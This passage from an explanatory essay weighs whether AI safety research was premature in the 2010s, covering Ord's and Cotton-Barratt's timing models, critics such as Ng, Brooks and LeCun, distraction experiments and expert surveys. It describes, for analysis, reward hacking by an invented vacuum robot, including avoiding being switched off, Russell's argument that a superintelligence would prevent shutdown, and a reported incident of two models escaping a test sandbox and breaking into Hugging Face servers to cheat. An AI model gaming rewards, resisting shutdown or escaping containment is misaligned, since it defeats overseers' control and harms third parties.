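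Ord thought it equally plausible that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He did not say whether both of his figures use the same baseline. If they do, an hour of such work in 2014 was worth over a hundred hours of specific research. He had not measured either figure, and he asked for quantitative models.

### What 1,000 hours would achieve

Suppose someone has 1,000 hours to give now and can spend them on direct research, on training researchers or on setting the direction of the field. The results can be compared by converting them into hours of well-aimed research done just before human-level AI arrives. The assumptions are invented, apart from the one-tenth, which is the upper end of Ord's estimate:

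- Research loses three percentage points of its value for each year that it precedes human-level AI. It keeps 10% of its value if people do it 30 years ahead and 85% if they do it five years ahead.
- 1,000 hours of teaching give the field one extra researcher, who starts after four years and then contributes 500 hours a year.
- 1,000 hours of thought about which problems matter make everyone else's research 2% more valuable, starting after two years. The field does 10,000 hours of research a year.

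| Use of 1,000 hours now | Value if 30 years remain | Value if 5 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct research | 100 hours | 850 hours |
| Training researchers | 7,930 hours | 490 hours |
| Setting direction | 3,250 hours | 570 hours |

With 30 years left, the new researcher works for 26 of them and does 13,000 hours of research, which keep 61% of their value on average. With five years left, she works for only one, so the ranking of the options reverses. On these assumptions, direct research is the best choice only when fewer than about six years remain.

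The ranking for 30 years is fairly secure. Even if direct research lost no value, it would be worth 1,000 hours, against 13,000 for training, because one person's effort now can lead to many years of work by someone else. The ranking for five years could easily change, because training would be worth 970 hours and rank above direct research if it took three years instead of four.

### When early research is still worth doing

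The example assumes that research does not affect what anyone else does, and Ord's exceptions are all cases where it does. People may need some specialist research early to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to study. Research can also make the subject academically respectable enough to attract mainstream scientists. A movement that stays abstract for a long time will find it hard to raise money and keep its members. A reader who replied to Ord in 2014 added that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it, and that concrete work teaches things that theorising does not.

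These side effects can outweigh the research itself. If 1,000 hours of research done 30 years ahead have a one in ten chance of attracting the same extra researcher as the teaching did, their value rises from 100 hours to about 890. The exceptions are so broad that they could excuse almost any project, but they still help in choosing between projects. An experiment testing whether simple AI systems learn to resist being switched off would help people judge whether Omohundro's argument about survival applies to real machines. People would learn much less from a detailed control system for a machine of unknown design.

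The views that work should begin now and that it is too early for technical work are therefore partly compatible. Someone can believe that nobody in 2015 could usefully design controls for human-level AI and still want universities to train people who could do so later. Hawking made two requests in his Reddit answer. He asked researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence, a change of course that is worth more the earlier it happens. He also said that research on making AI beneficial should start today, but that work may lose most of its value if people do it too soon. Shanahan's milder suggestion that researchers start thinking about the issues is closer to the first request.

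Training people early reconciles Hawking only with critics who thought the work could not yet be done well. Critics who think present harms matter more will object to the training as well, since it takes able people away from work on those harms. Critics who think human-level AI is centuries away will also object, because the people trained now will have retired long before anyone needs them.

### If AI might come early

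Ord assumed that 25 to 35 years would pass before most of the risk from AI arrived. He based this on an expert survey with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers. But the experts gave only even odds of reaching that level by those dates, so his advice suited AI arriving around then better than AI arriving much sooner.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this possibility deserves more direct research than its probability alone would suggest. Many people will have a chance to work on risks that arrive late, but only those alive and working now can do anything about risks that arrive early. He compared the value of an extra unit of work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with one aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

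value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability that AI arrives in that period, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is the total amount of work done on the problem before AI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because work has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour then counts ten times as much on a problem that will get 1,000 hours in total as on one that will get 10,000.

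He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant if it came soon, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on AI coming soon was about three times as valuable as direct work on AI coming later.

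Cotton-Barratt's second model covers only growth. It assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially and raising it by 1% now keeps it 1% higher until AI arrives. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that three times as much had been done on the later problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this measure, effort aimed at later AI was about one and a half times as valuable.

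Each model leaves out what the other includes, and Cotton-Barratt expected the true answer to fall between their results. The inputs were guesses by a handful of colleagues, who disagreed widely. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of each quantity gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The models support his conclusion that neither kind of work is clearly better by several orders of magnitude, but they cannot show that either is three times better.

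Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early AI because they hate to look silly. If the chance of early AI is 1%, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of appearing to have wasted that time, even if preparing was the right decision.

Seven years later, Cook and Corlouer (2022) published a more detailed model for funders in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Hawking called full AI). The model includes AI forecasts, investment growth and diminishing returns, and allows for a late "fire alarm", after which a funder knows when AGI will arrive and wants to spend everything left. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. In most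 cases, though, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest. This is far smaller than the tenfold differences Ord described, but he was comparing kinds of work rather than times to spend money.

### Ord's advice in 2026

In a 2014 essay, Ord recommended that the following decade lean towards growth, self-improvement and course setting, with more direct research in the decades after that. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, brought the essay back and asked whether the decade's resources had gone to the right things. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money.) He ran a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One person who leaned towards agreeing wrote that the movement still lacked the talent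 and power that big problems demand, and that it had several times drained people and money from projects that were recruiting well. Another suggested that it might have been worth investing in the kind of growth pursued by the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones.

These replies are weak evidence. They concern a whole movement that includes AI safety, and they came from members of the community whose growth was in question. Nobody compared what the extra recruits would have achieved with what the research achieved.

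Two months later, Ord gave his own forecast in *Broad Timelines*. His median date was 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. That is close to the 2040 he had cited in 2014 for a less demanding kind of AI, but the time left had fallen from 26 years to 12. His 80% interval ran from 3 years to 100, which leaves a one in ten chance that such AI arrives within three years. In the invented example, training is still worth about five times as much as direct research with 12 years left, but it is worth nothing with three, because the new researcher would not have started work by then.

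Ord argued that people should plan for the whole range of possible arrival dates. He wanted governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early AI, but thought that people already working on AI risk might be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field, training students, or foundational research. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of such AI arriving within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He acknowledged that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. He also cited slow projects of his own that had succeeded, though these examples don't establish how often such projects succeed. One was Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded in 2009 whose more than 10,000 members give part of their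 income to charity.

One reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* thought that most people should still concentrate on early AI. They put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years at 50%, and argued that work is easier to aim at a world much like the present one. They also expected work designed for early AI to remain useful if AI came late, but thought that, in practice, work designed for late AI was less likely to be useful if AI came early. If so, nearsightedness does much less harm than Ord supposed in 2014, because research aimed at the near future would not go to waste. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, distinguishes how likely AI is to arrive at a given time from how much good an effort would do if it did, two questions that this debate tends to merge.

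Ord returned to the question in July 2026 in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. According to the summary published with it, the chance that AI arrives too soon might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but the project could still be the best choice if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much. Ord compared the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan at once, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, but it should also start on the earthworks. Ord preferred that people specialise according to their opportunities, so long as somebody was preparing for each plausible date.

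## Why did many AI researchers call the work premature?

Ord's advice to prepare for every plausible date assumes that dangerous AI might arrive within a lifetime and that people can already do something useful about it. Several prominent AI researchers doubted one or both of these assumptions when Hawking gave his warnings. Some thought the danger was too distant, some saw no way to research it well yet, and some thought other work was more useful. Critics often moved between these views in a single interview, which makes their arguments hard to assess, because a good reply to one doesn't answer the others.

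### The danger is too distant

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview with Splinter, he explained why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He said evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but he compared working on it now to working on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might become a pressing problem there if people colonise the planet hundreds of years from now, he said, but working on it today is not productive.

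Ng also gave a technical reason to think human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people. He inferred that humans learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

The translation example shows that the systems of 2015 learned inefficiently, but it does not show how long researchers would take to find better algorithms, or that a machine must learn as efficiently as a person before it can be dangerous. Ng repeated the Mars comparison on the question-and-answer site Quora. He wrote there, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough and that nobody could predict when one would come. That view is inconsistent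 with confidence that human-level AI is centuries away.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had made a similar argument in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (November 2014). He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning let machines sort pictures and spot a jet engine about to fail, but gave them no intentions and little understanding. A Roomba circles the spot where it detects dirt by sound, but it does not know that people or houses exist. To harm people on purpose, a machine would have to understand them well enough to outwit them.

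Brooks did not think faster computers would supply that understanding. He noted that winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that this took new mathematics as well as computing power. He also pointed to Cyc, a project that had spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge as logical sentences without producing a system that had even a simple understanding of the world.

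These are good reasons to think that human-level AI would be hard to build, but they are weaker grounds for predicting when it will be built. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between those of experts and those of other people. The forecasters strongly favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing and that the timescale was "a completely open question". Hawking told Reddit users much the same a year later. Brooks's conclusion undermines his own estimate of "most likely, centuries" as much as anyone else's.

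Other critics gave dates that did not conflict with Hawking's forecast of a hundred years. Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, told the news agency AFP that full AI would not come in his lifetime and was probably still many decades away (Ingham and Mollard, 2014, *Artificial intelligence*).

The most official statement that the danger was distant came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that appoints a panel of experts to report on the field every five years. The first panel included Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely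 to in the near future.

Hawking had not said the threat was imminent, so the finding does not contradict him. The panel considered the years up to 2030, and someone can accept all its findings about them and still think a problem expected in 2060 needs work now. Russell objected to a different sentence, in which the panel wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He took this as a claim that human-level AI is impossible, and complained that the panel gave no argument for it. His reading is too strong, because the panel wrote "probably" and was describing the robots of films, but he was right that such a claim needs an argument.

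The panel did accept that some problems need attention before they arrive. Its chair, the computer scientist Peter Stone, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* that AI would create profound challenges for jobs and incomes "that we should begin addressing now". Stone and Hawking both supported preparing early, but for different dangers.

Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that it was more like planning to move to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe. His version makes the move more likely and also gives people less time to respond to the problem. Overpopulation builds up over generations, so settlers could see it coming and respond, but they would need air when they landed. Whether controlling AI is more like limiting a population or supplying air depends on how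 quickly AI becomes powerful and whether people would survive the first serious failure. Hawking expected an intelligence explosion, so he had reason to prefer Russell's comparison. Someone who expects slow progress and many small failures could keep Ng's, even if human-level AI were only thirty years away.

The distance of a threat is also a weaker excuse for inaction when the possible harm is very large. The philosopher Huw Price, who had a stake in the dispute as a former academic director of the two Cambridge centres that Hawking supported, made this case in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price (2023) argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a benchmark, with about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. He suggested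 that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

A critic would need extraordinary confidence to meet that standard. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 90% sure dangerous AI will not arrive within fifty years, and thinks it has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it does. She is accepting a 1% risk of extinction, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. The comparison is loose, because a flight lasts a few hours and airlines repeat it millions of times a year, while people develop a technology once, but the gap is so wide that a fairer unit would probably not close it. Price's principle shows when a danger deserves attention, but not that working on it decades in advance makes it any smaller.

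### Nobody can yet do the work well

Safety researchers in 2015 had no knowledge of human-level AI comparable to what an engineer planning for Mars knows about the planet's atmosphere and the needs of human lungs. Ng made this point in a part of the interview quoted less often than the joke about Mars. He said evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that."

Ng attributed his ignorance of how to reduce the danger to its distance, but people can lack that knowledge even when a danger is near, and the objection is stronger in that form. The benefit of early research is roughly the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the proportion by which the research would reduce it. If AI has a 50% chance of causing disaster and a research programme would cut that chance by a tenth, the benefit is five percentage points. If disaster is certain, the same programme's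 benefit is ten points. A programme that achieves nothing has no benefit in either case, however near or terrible the danger is. Arguments about dates and Price's argument about the size of the harm concern only the danger, so neither answers someone who thinks research would do nothing to reduce it. Szilard was in a similar position before 1938, when the danger he foresaw was real but he could do little about it.

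Ng's remark is only modest evidence that the second number was zero, because he was describing what he knew how to do, and he had not tried. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported that Ng admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about. He did not object to others forming committees to study the matter, but did not want to be on one. Still, he was among the most accomplished machine-learning engineers in the world, and if he could not think of a first experiment, Hawking's supporters needed to supply one, since Hawking had not.

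Four days after the BBC interview, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and philosopher at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, told AFP that Hawking was "over the top" in predicting technology that would develop separately from humans. He said, "There is no data to back this opinion." This is a weak argument that the danger is small, because nobody has data about an event that has never happened, and Ganascia had none to show that AI would stay under control.

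Ganascia's point works better as an argument about research. Scientists find their mistakes by comparing their ideas with observations. If they design controls for a machine that does not exist, they cannot observe whether the design fails, and they may spend years refining a solution to the wrong problem. This is the worst case of what Ord called nearsightedness. Ord thought early research would keep some of its value, but Ganascia's point, taken this far, implies that it would have none and that the researchers could not discover this.

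The best reply is that researchers could already state some of the problems for existing methods and study them without a superintelligent machine. Russell identified one in what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective always leaves something out. Russell thought such objectives were already doing damage in social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks had learned to manipulate users' preferences.

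A simpler, invented example is a later model of Brooks's vacuum cleaner that learns by trial and error and scores a point for each bit of dirt its sensor detects. Cleaning the floor once might earn it 100 points and leave no more dirt to collect. But it could keep scoring all day if it learned to knock over a flowerpot, vacuum up the soil and let it spill out again. It needs no malice and no idea that people exist to do this, so it lacks everything Brooks thought a dangerous AI would require.

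A researcher could build this robot in a simulation, count how often it learns to spill soil, and try a different scoring rule. If the new rule rewards a clean floor at the end of the day, the robot may learn to block the door, because people bring in dirt. The researcher could also deduct points for time spent switched off and see whether the robot starts to avoid the person who carries the remote control. Each trial would produce the kind of data that Ganascia said was missing. In 2016 a group of researchers published a list of such problems.

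Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, doubted that researchers had a problem to study. He argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Stuart Russell replied that a machine will try to stay switched on as a step towards almost any objective, an argument Hawking had borrowed from Steve Omohundro. LeCun was right that machines need not inherit human emotions, but Russell's argument depends on machines planning ahead, not on their having emotions. Most systems in use at the time did not plan ahead.

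Brooks claimed that a program clever enough to subvert human society to reach its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answered that it might understand them and still ignore them, because its objective gave it no reason to avoid them. His answer is persuasive for machines built on the standard model, but it leaves open whether developers could use a machine's understanding of people to give it a better objective, which would make the problem easier than Russell feared.

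The reply about existing methods refutes the claim that nobody could do anything in 2015, but not the worry that the results would be of little use later. Russell himself gave a reason for that worry when he argued that people will not be able to switch off a superintelligent machine, because it will have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it. A vacuum cleaner cannot do that, so a remedy might work on it only because the machine is too simple to get round it. What researchers learn about how objectives go wrong seems more likely to carry over to later systems than particular remedies. Robin Hanson's broader case for waiting until the systems exist relies on the same doubt about how useful early results would be.

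### Other work is more useful

Ng thought people who wanted to reduce the harm from AI should focus on job losses instead. In March 2016, the day after a Google program beat a leading player at the board game Go, he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years. He suggested that governments pay people a basic income or, if Americans were not ready for that, pay them to study. In his answer on Quora, he also wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

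Ng gave no example of a misallocated resource, and little money was going to long-term risk at the time. If the whole $1.75 million spent on it in 2014 had gone to retraining workers instead, at a hypothetical cost of $10,000 each, it would have helped 175 people. But researchers' time and politicians' attention are also scarce, and a famous physicist can easily draw much of that attention.

Etzioni complained that people who predicted doom ignored the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Russell replied that the benefits depend on avoiding disaster, and gave the example of nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Other causes, such as cost, may explain part of that fall. Etzioni's complaint applies to people who want to stop or slow AI, but Hawking had asked only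 for research on its risks alongside its development.

The charge that distant risks distract people from present harms became common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016, the year Calo also served on the AI100 panel. In 2023 the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. It also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

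Price criticised the editors for questioning the motives of scientists instead of assembling the expertise to answer them. Motives are a poor guide here because each side has suspected the other's, and their suspicions conflict. The editors thought talk of extinction served the AI industry, while Russell suspected that AI researchers denied the risk because they saw it as an attack on their field.

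### Testing the distraction argument

Warnings about extinction might make the public worry less about bias or fraud. They might also lead governments, universities and donors to spend less on those problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite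 real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the June experiment, they rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones, though about equal in impact.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group. The table gives the changes and their p-values, which are corrected for the large number of comparisons. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large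 as the one observed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
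| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not repeat it. The two experiments also differed in that half the participants in the second were British, and each participant in the second rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the title of their article.

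*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, drew a stronger conclusion from the result, that the distraction claim is false. But the participants read five headlines once, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect. They had also lived through the public debate of 2023, so even the control group had probably heard the warnings before. Most importantly, a person can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas a ministry that hires ten experts on extinction may be unable to hire ten on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as questions that the experiments leave open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented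 harms less visible.

Warnings about extinction may not affect the public enough to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

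The evidence on whether concern about long-term risk distracts institutions from nearer dangers is mostly anecdotal. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of Britain's House of Lords worried about its effect on policymakers. They called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. But they also thought catastrophe could not be ruled out, and noted that nobody had indicators to give early warning of it. Developing such indicators is itself a form of safety research. A proper test for distraction would compare how funders, universities and regulators divided their money and staff before and after they took up long-term risk.

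### Research that serves both

The conflict over resources is smaller if the same research reduces both kinds of harm, which is often the case when a system does something its users did not intend. A program that learns to pick job applicants by imitating an employer's past choices will also imitate the employer's prejudices, because matching past choices is a poor substitute for choosing well. Russell's warning about superintelligence is also about the difference between the objective people give a machine and what they want. Methods for finding out what a program has learned, or for correcting its objective, could help with both.

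Safety research helps less when AI does exactly what its owner wants. A government that uses AI to watch its critics, or a company that uses it to replace clerks, has no alignment problem in the sense used here, and better alignment might make its system more effective. Ng proposed addressing unemployment through income and education, and no discovery about controlling superintelligence would replace those measures. Critics who care most about surveillance or jobs are therefore right that safety research is not a substitute for what they want.

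*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two kinds of harm in another way, arguing that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody ever builds a human-level system. The paper is presented as a first step and does not estimate how likely this is. If the argument is right, someone who cares only about human extinction still has a reason to fund work on present harms, so it supports Hawking's critics at least as much as it supports Hawking.

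Price concluded from these links that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit people's later choices. He accepted that money and time are limited, but thought that this favoured a joint approach over separate groups of specialists. That is sensible advice for a regulator who needs inspectors able to examine an AI system for any fault, but it is less helpful to a donor who can fund only one of two applicants.

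### Where the critics stand now

The third AI100 panel took a very different tone from the first. The panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published its report on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the report's twelve main conclusions. One, which covers both sides of the distraction dispute, is that dangers once regarded as science fiction have begun to appear and that the ethical problems already familiar in 2021 need more attention than before.

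Infobae describes an incident from that July, which OpenAI confirmed. Two of the company's models escaped the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking ability and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to cheat on the test. The incident fits Hawking's claim that a machine can do damage without malice, by pursuing its goal competently. It does not refute the 2016 finding, because it did not threaten humankind and cheating on a test is not a self-sustaining long-term goal.

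Wooldridge also closed his talk on the report, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), by asking why the field's own experts underestimated how far they could get by training larger models on more data. Brooks's argument that more computing power would not bring understanding was an early example of this scepticism. He has remained sceptical. In 2018 he began publishing a list of dated predictions, which he was still grading publicly every January as of 2026. He expected no robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none with any real idea of its own existence until after 2050. These are only the earliest dates he expected, so they are a much weaker claim than the "few hundred years" of 2014.

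Ng's objection no longer depends on how far off advanced AI is. In February 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that he would rather talk about responsible AI than AI safety, because particular applications can be unsafe but the underlying technology is not. LeCun wrote in August 2025 that designers should build AI that can act only to fulfil the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy, and said he had argued for this for years. His proposal gives designers a safety problem to solve, which is closer to Hawking's request than LeCun's remark about self-preservation suggests, although LeCun expects the solution to come with a different kind of AI from today's language models. Etzioni turned to a present harm and founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that detected political deepfakes during the 2024 elections and closed in early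 2025.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical position. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool people can control, and that it will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than laboratories invent them. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. They argue that if a system misread its instructions badly enough to be dangerous, it would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

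Narayanan and Kapoor do not call all preparation premature. They want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about the risks and to make society more resilient to whatever harm AI does. They disagree with Hawking mainly about whether people will get a second chance. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support to each side. People survived the failure and could learn from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their argument relies on developers finding faults before they put a system to serious use, and these models did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

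## How many AI researchers held each view?

The views of a few prominent researchers such as Ng, Brooks and Etzioni don't show what the rest of the field thought. In 1972, long before Hawking's warnings, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs thought the risk negligible. Most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

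### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013 and published the first results in 2014, the year of Hawking's warnings. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied (31%). They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is an easier standard than human-level AI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

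In another question, respondents assumed that such a machine would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's average for the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
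| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and these attendees were much more worried than the other two groups. Even so, the most cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average.

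Müller and Bostrom concluded that the results were "reason enough to do research into the possible impact of superintelligence". They had not asked whether such research could achieve anything, so Ng could have accepted every figure in the table without knowing what to work on.

Sceptics may also have been less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. The letter to the most cited authors mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, which has "Dangers" in its subtitle. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Two of the three belonged to the most cited group and expected the machine earlier than that group's median. Their answers give no sign that those who did not reply were more sceptical, but two people are too few to tell.

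### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent its 193 fellows an anonymous one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

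In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked the experts whether superintelligence was a threat. They wrote that he had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who expected superintelligence later than that was not worried about it. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", but he was worried. They added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

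Their main objection is correct. A fellow who expected superintelligence to arrive in 2045 and destroy humanity would have given the same answer as one who expected it to arrive in 2500 and looked forward to it. Hawking could have given that answer too, since he expected computers to overtake people within a century.

Dafoe and Russell offered thin evidence in return. They pointed out that more than half of the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. Dafoe was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

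In his November response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still described his poll as unique data about the risk of AI, and did not answer the complaint that it asked only about dates.

### Is the problem worth working on today?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes AI Impacts' first survey of AI researchers, from May and June 2016. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. Some respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument about highly advanced AI, in which he warns that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues then asked them how valuable it is "to work on this problem today,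 compared to other problems in AI".

In 2016, 63% of those who answered said working on the problem was less valuable than working on other problems (41% less valuable and 22% much less), 28% said it was as valuable, and about 8% said it was more valuable (7% more valuable and 1.4% much more).

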